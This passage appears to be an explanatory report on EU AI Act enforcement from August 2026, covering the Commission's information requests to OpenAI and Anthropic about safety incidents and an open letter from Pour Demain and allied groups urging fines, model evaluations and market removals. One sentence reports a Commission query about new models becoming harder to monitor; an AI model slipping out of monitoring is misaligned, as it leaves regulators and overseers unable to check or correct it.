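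EU lawmakers have so far moved towards lighter duties. For example, certain users of high-risk AI systems will not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than in the original Act. A new approval procedure for models is therefore unlikely in the near future.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the question for Pour Demain was whether the Commission would use them. It can now interview company staff during investigations and has set up a tool for workers to report violations confidentially.

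By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Pour Demain wanted the Commission to go further. With The Future Society and CeSIA, two other organisations that work on AI policy and safety, it called for full enforcement in an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the EU's member states. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined the appeal, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

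The letter calls for the Commission to follow up its questions with stronger measures where necessary, such as evaluating models, fining companies and removing models from the market. It also calls for the EU to check what companies report, including their use of computing power and their models' results in safety tests. This continues Pour Demain's earlier work on access, because an authority that cannot examine a model has to rely on what the company says about it.

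Full enforcement could also hurt Europeans. If the Commission took a widely used model off the market, hospitals and firms that had built it into their products would have to replace it. The organisations argue that enforcement would benefit European companies. This is plausible for companies that already follow the rules and compete with others that do not, but less so for a business that depends on an American model. The effects depend largely on whether the Commission would use its strongest powers, or whether the possibility alone would make companies cooperate.

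The letter's recipients also have limited power, because the Commission enforces the AI Act and national leaders cannot order it to fine a company. They can give it political support and money, which matter when the companies are powerful and mostly American. They could also act directly on the letter's international demand, that the EU back Canada's proposed "Technology Stability Board" for AI. According to Uuk, the EU was already renewing its push for a global AI agreement, hoping that President Trump's losses in the November midterm elections would make one easier to reach. The Commission was still gathering information from the companies in late November.
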